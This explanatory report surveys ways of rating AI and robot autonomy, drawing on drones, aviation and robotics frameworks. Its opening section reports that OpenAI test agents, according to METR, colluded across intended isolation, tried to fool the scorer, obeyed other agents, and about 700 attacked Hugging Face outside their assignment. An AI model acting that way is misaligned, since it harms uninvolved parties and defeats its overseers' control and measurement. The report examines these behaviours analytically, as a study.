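In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, many of them for days. Each was told to break into a target program through one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would not count. OpenAI had fixed the goal and much of the method, yet about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the assignment.

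METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how this happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The test's creators had unintentionally included many tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. They began working together to find a general way to fool the program that scored the test, a project that nobody at OpenAI had assigned. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project.

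METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
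| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agent was assigned to exploit a particular weakness, and a passing score was only supposed to show that it had done so. An agent that tries to get the score without the exploit has replaced its assigned goal with the measure of success. Most of these reasons could also be read as methods. An agent that wants to pass an impossible test may look for information about the scorer, and on this reading it kept its goal and broke the rules on how to pursue it, but that assumes the goal was to pass.

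Other behaviour is harder to explain as a method of completing the assigned task. Some agents tried to help the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Some of these agents had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but OpenAI had not given them the aim of helping the others.

The agents do not seem to have misunderstood their assignment either. In the samples that METR checked, agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended, and ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. Their goal latitude was low if rated by what OpenAI allowed, but much higher if rated by what they did. A rating based on the instructions alone would not have indicated the risk of an attack. Under Ferreira's rule, the agents remained delegated even while they acted outside their assignment, as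 long as OpenAI could revoke it.

The counts in the table are rough because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and had no time to inspect the labels closely. It is also unclear how far these aims were the agents' own. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Under Castelfranchi's relational view, a rater must specify from whom an agent is autonomous. An agent that abandoned its test because another agent told it to was acting more independently of OpenAI, but not of the other agents.

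## Why did defence and aviation experts reject single autonomy levels?

The problem of rating autonomy arose with military drones and airliners well before it arose with AI agents. Like agents, these aircraft do several jobs at once, with different amounts of human control over each. Experts in both fields tried numbered levels, and some later abandoned them.

### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In March 2010, the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked it how the armed forces could make more use of autonomy, and the board answered in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of Draper Laboratory co-chaired the task force, whose ten other members included academics, defence-company staff and three retired generals and admirals. The task force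 took briefings from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and from companies such as Boeing and General Atomics.

The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. It found that they underused proven functions such as automatic landing, partly because some military leaders imagined computers taking uncontrolled action. It argued that talk of levels added to this fear by presenting commanders and computers as opponents, even though people supervise every such system to some degree.

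After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels, the task force advised the Pentagon to abandon the levels. It complained that they draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels suggest that machine intelligence comes in separate steps, and that a type of vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission. The military services had turned levels into development plans, with the computer functions required at each level as milestones. The task force blamed these plans for brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. It relied on what its members saw and heard during their review, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects that used levels with projects that didn't.

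### One drone at several levels

The task force's strongest argument, which holds however a project is managed, is that a system can be at several levels at once. A mission consists of many functions, such as steering, watching video and checking for faults, and several of them run at the same time. Designers can divide each function differently between the person and the computer, and the division can change during the mission. A level describes only one such division, so when functions running at the same time are divided differently, no single level describes the system.

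Suppose a crew sends a surveillance drone to look for a stolen truck. The table rates four of the drone's functions on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which runs from the computer giving no help to the person having no say.

| Function | During the search | If the radio link fails | During landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 7: follows the planned route and reports its position | 7: keeps flying and reports later | 1: the pilot flies by hand |
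| Changing the route | 5: proposes a detour for the pilot to approve | 7: turns for home and reports later | 1: the pilot decides |
| Finding the truck on video | 1: an analyst watches | Stopped | Stopped |
| Handling electrical faults | 8: reroutes power and reports only if asked | 8: the same | 8: the same |

During the search, the drone's functions are at levels 7, 5, 1 and 8 at the same time. The level for changing the route also moves from 5 to 7 to 1 during the flight. Anyone who wants one level for the whole drone has to choose which function counts. The highest value, 8, makes the drone look almost independent, although only a person can find the truck. The lowest, 1, rates it the same as a model aircraft flown by hand.

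SAE's car levels allow for changes during a trip, and they deal with simultaneous functions by rating only driving and leaving out other jobs, such as choosing the destination. The task force's argument therefore rules out a single level for a whole machine that does many jobs, but not a level for each job. Every cell in the table uses an ordinal scale without difficulty. A coding agent that edits files freely but needs approval to install software likewise has a clear level for each of those actions, but no obvious overall level.

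### Three views in place of a number

The Defense Science Board proposed that reviewers examine each design from three views instead of using a scale. The "cognitive echelon" view covers the chain of command. An operator steers the vehicle and runs its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. At each rank, reviewers ask which functions the computer handles and which the person keeps. The task force found that most autonomy was at the operator's level. At higher ranks, staff often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

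The "mission dynamics" view covers changes over time. Before takeoff, software can plan routes and set limits on what the vehicle may do alone. In flight, it can follow the route and watch for signs that the plan is out of date. Afterwards it can bring the vehicle home, land it and start sorting the data.

The remaining view covers five trade-offs, in which more autonomy can improve one part of a system and harm another.

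| Trade-off | Possible gain | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | Breakdowns in unfamiliar ones |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Less computation | Sticking to a plan that no longer fits |
| Central or distributed control | Decisions at the right rank | High cost of coordination |
| Local or global view | Detail suited to the area of action | Too much data and slower decisions |
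| Short-term or long-term goals | Trust in how the system handles risk | Breakdown of cooperation |

The Predator, a military drone, shows why the task force cared about these trade-offs. It collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. People still handled takeoff and landing, and automating both could have cut its operating costs by 30%. Planners had expected drones to fly about 20 patrols, but commanders later wanted 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could need 170 support staff. An autonomy level assigned to the aircraft would not reflect any of this work on the ground.

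The three views give reviewers questions to ask about a design but no way to establish whether one drone is more autonomous than another. The task force offered them only as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

### Sheridan's levels as description

The task force itself defended Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at any given time in a mission. It said others then misread them as a development plan, in which a vehicle has one level, autonomy means handing a complete task to the computer, and each level is harder to build than the last.

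Other evidence supports this defence. Sheridan and Verplank treated the degree of automation as one influence on how people control undersea vehicles, alongside the demands of the task and the integration of sensors with controls. In a text for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan divides the human supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience, and concludes that no single model covers them all.

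The drone is a problem for people who assign one level to a whole product, as Feng and colleagues do with their example systems. If a level instead describes one function at one moment, an observer can record several levels for the drone. This approach still assumes that the levels are in a consistent order, which other critics dispute.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, adopted the task force's argument and added their own reasons. David Woods, one of the four authors, had sat on the task force, so the article isn't independent confirmation of that argument.

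Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can have one without the other, and they name the error that results in each case.

Under-reliance means giving a capable machine too little freedom. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more on their own than NASA let them. A failure would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust the rovers, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than it can handle, such as letting a drone land itself in crosswinds too strong for its software.

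Suppose a rater scores both machines from 1 to 5. The rover gets 4 for self-sufficiency and 2 for self-directedness, and the drone gets 2 and 4. Each is more autonomous than the other in one sense. Averaging the scores gives both machines a 3, although the rover wastes its engineers' time and the drone may crash. Both problems come from a mismatch between the two scores, so a rater must keep the scores separate to detect them.

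A defender of levels could reply that self-sufficiency is capability, and that only self-directedness is autonomy. Feng and colleagues similarly separate autonomy from capability. The drone could then rank above the rover, but the ranking would no longer show whether either machine is self-sufficient. The two senses are also sometimes hard to separate. Bradshaw and colleagues associate Luck and d'Inverno's definition of autonomy, generating one's own goals, with self-sufficiency, though an agent that sets its own goals also seems highly self-directed.

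The article's most direct objection to an ordinal scale is that "levels aren't consistently ordinal", because it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. A drone that changes course without approval is clearly more autonomous in that respect than one that has to ask. It is harder to rank two programs when one diagnoses engine faults alone but never acts on them, and the other shuts down an engine once the pilot agrees. The first has more freedom in its analysis, but the second can do more to the aircraft. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that levels treat such different kinds of work as equivalent.

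They add that autonomy depends on the setting. A thermostat manages a house well without supervision, but a typical home model would fail outdoors in Antarctica. A rating of its self-sufficiency therefore needs to specify where it will operate. Several of their other reasons are about design. For instance, levels give software designers too little guidance and don't help people and machines work as a team. These are good reasons not to plan a project around levels, but they don't show that levels measure autonomy badly.

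### Airlines that dropped their levels

Some airlines reached a similar conclusion after using levels in daily operations. In a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) examined how pilots use automation. Abbott, McKenney and Railsback led the group, whose 34 members came mostly from airlines, manufacturers, the FAA, and pilots' and industry associations, and again included David Woods.

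The group found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of automation levels, arranged in a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, several decided that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can select the autopilot, which steers the aircraft, separately from the autothrottle, which controls engine power. They can also use the flight director, which displays steering guidance, and the flight management system, which stores and computes the route, in different combinations.

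If pilots could turn each of these four features on or off independently, they would have 16 combinations. A hierarchy that adds one feature at a time has only five levels, from none to all four, so it leaves out 11 combinations. One pilot might use the autopilot and set engine power by hand, while another steers by hand and uses the autothrottle. Neither uses all of the other's automation plus something more, so the hierarchy has no natural place for both.

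Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to switch it all off and fly manually. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warned that this advice may be too simple. In some aircraft and situations, it may be better to disengage the autopilot but leave the automatic control of engine power on. A pilot trained only to "go down a level" might not consider that option.

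The airlines that changed their policies let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. The group drew this finding mainly from interviews, and did not name the airlines or measure whether flights became safer. The case therefore shows that experienced users found the hierarchy inaccurate, but not that it caused accidents. The group also found that no single policy was best for every airline.

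Later advice moved further from levels. In 2016, *Recommendation 16-10* from ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, urged airlines to base their policies on managing the aircraft's flight path, for which pilots are always responsible, and to treat automation as a set of tools for that task. The FAA issued its own guidance, *Flightpath Management*, in 2022.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes another case, from oil drilling. At an industry workshop in September 2014, a speaker reported that a technical group had considered levels of automation over five or six meetings. The speaker asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. Their silence is weak evidence, but it is relevant because they were engineers trying to automate drilling.

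Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, a researcher who defended levels as convenient for designers and pointed out that SAE had adopted them. They replied that SAE's scale is simple partly because it excludes features such as automatic emergency braking. But they also saw a problem if researchers replace the single hierarchy with a separate one for each function, or let the level change with the situation. The more researchers do this, the closer they come to describing every system as a unique case, and the less they can predict about a new one.

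### Three meanings of autonomy in weapons

Disputes about autonomous weapons have the same problem, and people also use "autonomous" to mean different things. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) separate three meanings in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

One meaning of "autonomy" is the relationship between the person and the machine. A semi-autonomous machine stops and waits for human input, a supervised one acts while a person watches and can intervene, and a fully autonomous one acts when nobody can intervene. Another meaning is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a toaster's switch, through a programmable thermostat's rules, to a thermostat that learns. A third is which function the machine performs on its own. An "autonomous car", for example, may do all the driving while its passenger chooses the destination.

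A landmine and a toaster match on the first two meanings of autonomy. Both use simple mechanical switches, and both work without a person once someone has set them. They differ only in function, but the landmine can kill. A scale based on human control, complexity or both would give them the same rating, so it couldn't predict risk without also accounting for function.

Scharre and Horowitz describe all three as dimensions, but only the first two have an order from less to more. The third is a list of functions, which for weapons includes finding, tracking and identifying targets, choosing which to attack, aiming, deciding when to fire, and guiding the weapon to the target. A missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person is autonomous in guidance but not in target selection. Scharre and Horowitz therefore ask which of these functions make a weapon autonomous when a machine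 performs them. Their answer can't be a level, because increasing a weapon's autonomy in steering doesn't make it autonomous in choosing targets.

They still use an ordered scale with three grades for human control. As in the table for the drone, they keep levels for individual functions and reject a single level for the whole system. The FAA makes a similar distinction in a safety framework for aircraft automation. It notes that various organisations use levels to describe how far a particular control task is automated, while others recommend a breakdown by function.

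### What the Pentagon did with the advice

The Pentagon doesn't have to follow the board's advice. In November 2012, four months after the task force reported, it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The directive's testing rules, quoted in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), cover "autonomous or semiautonomous systems", so the Pentagon kept at least a coarse distinction between weapons with more and less autonomy.

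The Defense Science Board (2016) returned to the subject four years later. Citing the article by Bradshaw and colleagues, it sometimes referred to autonomous "capabilities" instead of autonomous systems, since no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. It also followed the earlier advice to look at functions, sorting the underlying technology into sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and working in a team.

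The two studies disagree, however, about what autonomy means. The 2012 task force counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. The 2016 study required an autonomous machine to devise and choose between courses of action, and classed anything that follows fixed rules as automated. If a drone follows a fixed rule to fly home whenever it loses its radio link, that capability is autonomous by the 2012 definition but only automated by the 2016 one.

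Ilachinski, writing for the research organisation CNA, described autonomy as multi-dimensional and dependent on context, much as the task force had. But five years after the task force's report, developers and programme managers in the wider Pentagon community still had no agreed definition of autonomy and no common classification system to replace levels.

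## What have robotics researchers learned from rating robots?

In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to drop autonomy levels. Robotics researchers had by then spent a decade trying to improve them. Some rated robots in several respects and tried to combine the ratings. Others timed how long a robot could work before somebody had to help it.

### A chart for military aircraft

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described an early attempt to rate the autonomy of drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), in *Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck Do You Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* (2002). He wanted to measure autonomy, not intelligence, and counted a machine as autonomous only if it makes choices. The Defense Science Board used the same criterion in 2016.

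The chart has eleven rows, from 0 for a remotely piloted aircraft to 10 for full autonomy. Its columns follow a military decision cycle: observe, orient, decide and act. An aircraft can match row 5 in one column and row 3 in another, which leaves its overall level unclear. The lower rows describe how a single aircraft copes with faults and events, but from row 5 they involve coordination with other aircraft. A drone that works alone therefore can't rise much above row 4, however little help it needs.

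NASA engineers had a similar scale, with separate ratings from 1 to 8 for the same four steps. NIST, the US standards institute, recorded in notes from a November 2003 workshop that managers wanted a single number so they could say "my vehicle is a 5". Developers resisted combining the ratings. The wider debate was still open when Young (2007) proposed comparing an autonomous aircraft's success in simulated missions with a human operator's.

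### The three axes of ALFUS

The workshop was one of 17 that NIST sponsored between 2003 and 2007 for people who built, bought or used unmanned vehicles, including Clough. They produced a framework called ALFUS, which Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, set out along three axes:

- Mission complexity covers such things as the number of subtasks, the precision they need and how much planning the vehicle does during the mission.
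- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference.
- Human independence covers how much the vehicle does without a person.

The group wanted to measure more than the last axis, human independence, because that axis alone doesn't match what engineers mean by autonomy. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a wash, but engineers don't regard it as highly autonomous. The group at first used "level of autonomy" for all three axes together, but later kept that term for human independence alone and called the whole set "contextual autonomous capability". Under the later terms, a washing machine has a high autonomy level but little mission or environmental complexity.

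The group drafted this summary of the human independence axis:

| Level | Role of the human | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operates the vehicle by remote control | Not given |
| 1–3 | Makes the decisions and provides waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4–6 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7–9 | Sets strategic goals and receives information | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost none | Near zero |

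Even this one axis combines two measures that can give different levels. If an operator approves every decision but spends only 10% of the mission time doing so, the vehicle is at level 4 to 6 by the operator's role and level 7 to 9 by the time spent.

Environmental complexity was harder to measure. One proposal was to divide the number of moves open to the vehicle by the number acceptable for its task. In flat, open fields every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two of ten moves are acceptable, it is 5, and if none are, it is infinite. But a railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so the group suggested also rating the difficulty of the acceptable moves.

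### From task scores to a summary level

To score a mission, a rater would break it into tasks and subtasks and score the smallest subtasks on each measure. The rater would then weight and average the scores, and repeat this up the hierarchy until the whole mission had a score on each axis. In Huang and colleagues' example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission has to move to a position at a distance from its target. This subtask scores 6 on one measure, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

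That formula divides by the number of measures. An ordinary weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and gives 7.1. With the example's formula and weights, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. Until the group had guidelines, it planned to use only weights of 0 and 1, so each measure would count in full or not at all.

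They also doubted that an average was always suitable. A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. If it scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, the average is 5, but the lower score better indicates which missions it can handle.

A last step could have combined the three axes into one number. Most of the group thought this would oversimplify, and their diagram of the framework shows the number greyed out. Huang and colleagues still asked whether designers might trade a lower score on one axis for a higher score on another. Three vehicles scoring 5-5-5, 2-5-8 and 7-2-6 on mission, environment and human independence would all total 15, but the second would do simple missions with little help, while the third would do complex missions in easy surroundings.

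An appendix tries using such totals as levels, with each axis scored from 0 to 3. A vehicle under full remote control, on a complex mission in difficult surroundings, could then be at level 6 (3+3+0), the same level as a vehicle that scores 2 on every axis. The appendix assumes that a step on any axis counts equally, but presents this only as a hypothesis.

The individual scores were also hard to assign, even before anyone combined them. The group proposed rating an operator's workload as low, medium or high, but had not settled how much work counts as high. Walls or trees in a vehicle's way could count towards the complexity of either the mission or the environment. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, and a small one may do the reverse, so neither is harder for every vehicle. People also asked whether an ant has the same autonomy level as an unmanned vehicle if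 neither needs human help. Rating a vehicle in general, rather than on one mission, might require analysing every mission it could perform in every environment.

By 2007, documents including two ASTM International standards had used or cited the group's terminology, but its scoring scales were still unfinished. According to *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004), the group later became a subcommittee of SAE's committee on unmanned systems.

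### Ten levels of sensing, planning and acting

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) take a simpler approach in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act towards a task-specific goal without external control. For each of ten levels, they specify whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting.

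| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Teleoperation | Both | Human | Both |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Human | Both |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Human | Robot |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot |
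| 8. Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The order of the levels adds some information that the three ratings leave out. Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical ratings, but at level 5 the person chooses the plan, at level 6 the person may step in if the robot struggles, and at level 7 the robot can ask for help.

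The order of levels 8 and 9 is harder to justify. At level 8 the robot does all the sensing, but a person contributes to the plan by giving the robot a broad goal. At level 9, supervisory control, the robot does all the planning, but a person also monitors the surroundings. Ranking level 9 higher assumes that doing all the planning matters more than doing all the sensing, and nothing in the ratings supports that assumption.

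The scale also leaves out many possible robots. Sensing, planning and acting can each be rated in three ways, which makes 27 combinations, but the ten levels use only seven of them. For example, a walking frame might scan a room and plan a route by itself but leave all the movement to its user. It fits none of the ten levels, even though each of its functions can be rated clearly.

### How long a robot can work unattended

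Another approach replaces the levels with a clock. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Neglect tolerance describes how performance falls as that time passes. A robot's attention demand is the share of a person's time that it takes up:

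attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot working well again. Dividing 1 by the attention demand gives the fan-out, an estimate of how many such robots one person can manage at once.

Suppose a hospital has two delivery robots. Robot A follows a stored route and stops if something blocks it. Robot B steers around obstacles but gradually loses track of its position. Both start at 100% of their normal delivery rate, and the hospital wants someone to help when the rate falls to 60%. In empty corridors, A's rate falls by an average of 1 percentage point a minute and B's by 2. In crowded corridors, A's falls by 10 and B's by 4. Helping either robot takes two minutes.

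| Corridors | Robot | Neglect time | Attention demand | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A | 40 minutes | 5% | 21 |
| Empty | B | 20 minutes | 9% | 11 |
| Crowded | A | 4 minutes | 33% | 3 |
| Crowded | B | 10 minutes | 17% | 6 |

Robot A is more autonomous than robot B in empty corridors but less autonomous in crowded ones, though neither robot has changed. Giving each robot a single level would rank them wrongly in at least one of these settings.

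The order can also depend on what counts as acceptable performance. Suppose one robot works at its full rate for ten minutes and then stops, while another drops to 80% after five minutes and stays there. If the hospital requires 90%, the first has the longer neglect time, ten minutes against five. If it requires only 70%, the second has the longer neglect time, because it never needs help.

In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich evaluated three systems using secondary tasks, which occupy the operator with something other than the robot. They also measured the complexity of the robot's surroundings and the efficiency of its interface, since a robot that is slow to instruct takes up more of its operator's time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) applied neglect tolerance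 to teams of several robots.

Unlike autonomy levels, neglect time is on a ratio scale, but it doesn't measure what a robot can reach or damage in that time. It also rises with capability, so better navigation software can increase it without any change in what people allow the robot to do.

It also differs from duration without check-in, which is how long people actually leave the robot alone, whether or not its performance holds up. If a team leaves a coding agent alone for eight hours but its work becomes unacceptable after 20 minutes, the agent can produce bad work for seven hours and 40 minutes before anyone checks.

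### What robotics papers mean by autonomy

Human-robot interaction researchers often use "autonomy" without defining it. For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) searched two conferences and two journals in the field, up to July 2023, for papers with a word beginning "auton-" in the title, abstract or keywords. They kept 500 full research papers. Four researchers first classified 40 of them together to agree on a procedure, and then one classified each of the rest, consulting the others about ambiguous cases.

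In 238 of the papers, autonomy was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and the remaining 27 either mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work or were about human autonomy. Kim and colleagues sorted the definitions into six forms, and a paper could use more than one.

| Form of autonomy | What it measures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
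| Shared | How far the human and robot are both purposefully involved | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral judgements | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How far it takes physical action, such as moving freely or recharging itself | 4 |
| Intentional | How far it works towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

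Kim and colleagues argue that one-dimensional measures mix these forms of autonomy together. One study in their review found that people trusted a more autonomous robot more, and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because the first study seems to have varied how much a human intervened, and the second how well the robot could think.

They also object that many scales treat control as a fixed quantity to divide, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. In a drone swarm, the operator and the drones can both be heavily involved, while a robot that wanders at random involves no operator and has no goal. The wandering robot has more operational autonomy and the swarm has more intentional autonomy, so neither is more autonomous in both senses.

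Kim and colleagues classify ALFUS and the levels of Beer, Fisk and Rogers as one-dimensional scales. This description fits the human independence axis of ALFUS, but it leaves out the other two axes, which the ALFUS group added because it found human independence alone insufficient.

Kim and colleagues' six forms of autonomy would not work as six separate scales either. Shared autonomy combines operational and intentional autonomy, and it is highest when the human and robot are about equally involved. If the human withdraws completely, operational autonomy reaches its maximum and shared autonomy disappears. Kim and colleagues also say it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. Their counts are good evidence that researchers use the word "autonomy" in different ways, but the category of intentional autonomy rests on only three papers, so the taxonomy is partly a proposal for how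 researchers should use the word.

Later reviews have recorded autonomy in more detail. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno (2025) examined 70 studies of robots that help people through social interaction, for example in schools and clinics. They found no standard way to evaluate these robots' autonomy, so they recorded who handled each function separately. The functions include sensing through vision, hearing and touch, and acting through movement, speech and facial expression. A robot that sees for itself while a hidden experimenter chooses its words gets different ratings for vision and speech.

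Maure and Bruno's coding still involved decisions that affect the results. If a human and a robot handled vision together, they coded it as human. If the human's help was optional, they coded it as robot. They also ignored who set the goal, so a robot that a person had told to fetch food could still count as fully autonomous.

Single scales remain in use. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) cites Beer, Fisk and Rogers's ten levels and the five that Feng and colleagues wrote for AI agents. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends reporting what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous input, and who sets the goals and remains accountable, so that a single label doesn't hide important differences. The review also sorts robots on a single scale of four grades, from low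 to high autonomy, according to who has the authority to decide.

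## What do multi-dimensional autonomy profiles record?

An autonomy profile rates an agent separately on each of several dimensions, without combining the ratings into a total. Researchers and companies proposed several such schemes for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. They chose different dimensions, and few checked whether two people would rate the same agent the same way.

### Rating four properties of an agent

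In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from SAE's levels of driving automation. Efficacy is how far the agent can perceive and change its environment. It depends on the size of the agent's effects and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly (1), through goals the agent has to break into subgoals (3), to goals it generates itself (5). Generality runs from one task, such as a single game (1), through several different domains (3), to every human cognitive task (5).

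They applied the scheme to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Its efficacy is rated only 1 because nothing it does has an effect beyond a simulated board. Waymo's robotaxi drives itself, though it may ask for human help in unusual cases, and its mistakes on the road can be irreversible. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only when somebody acts on its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer. These two language models, from 2022 and 2024, are now several generations old, so their ratings illustrate the method but don't show how current agents would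 rate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the ratings separate because each informs a different decision. An agent's autonomy affects how closely someone should monitor it, and its efficacy affects which safety measures it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard the work is to check. A tester can compare an agent's summary of a document with a human's, but can't as easily check a long plan that trades off several aims. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

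Goal complexity mostly measures capability. Levels 1 to 4 describe how complicated a goal the agent can handle, and only level 5 adds the freedom to set goals or interpret vague ones. A vaguer instruction raises an agent's goal latitude but not its goal complexity, because the agent can handle the same goals as before.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their profiles dynamic because new tools can raise a model's efficacy and added memory can raise its goal complexity. They therefore favour reappraising each deployment regularly, but do not say how large a change requires a new profile. They also leave measuring the four dimensions to future work, and the only ratings they report are their own.

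### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and other engineers at ExxonMobil give each agent one level for capability (C1 to C5) and another for the autonomy the company allows it (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns results when called | A person calls the agent for each task |
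| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | The agent recommends and people act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person defines | The agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and finishes open-ended work towards a goal | People set goals and limits but don't approve each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts | People set only the policies |

An assessor rates capability first, and that rating caps the allowed autonomy, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. The assessor then asks whether the risk is acceptable, and lowers the autonomy level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the application.

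One of the company's deployed agents finds and fixes data gaps in a platform that takes in live readings from drilling sensors. When someone sends it a request, a supervising agent has one sub-agent find the gap, another read the logs and diagnose the cause, and a third start a repair job. Each sub-agent is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because it turns a broad goal into a series of steps.

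The company runs the agent at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data pipelines, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Because people can check the output against independent data and reverse the repairs, the company didn't lower the agent to A2. It could still do so without reassessing the agent's capability.

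A second deployed system helps engineers with about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can plan and use tools (C3), but it only gives advice (A2). An engineer may catch a bad recommendation before the equipment goes down a well, but a wrong choice is hard to undo after that.

Zheng and colleagues' scheme, with its two ratings, also separates agents that Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation would place together at level 3. A strong agent restricted by its developer might be rated C4 and A3, while one with a weaker model is rated C3 and A3.

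The allowed level still combines very different permissions. An A3 agent may need approval for its actions, or it may act without approval as long as someone can reverse or limit the damage. The cap on autonomy is also doubtful for simple systems. A pattern-recognition program that sorts parts on a production line would be C1, which limits it to A1, where a person calls it for each task. But a factory might reasonably leave it running alone all day.

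*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* makes a similar division, but between autonomy (the user's role) and agency (what the agent can do with its tools). Agency has these levels:

- Level 1: the agent only reasons and writes about what it is given.
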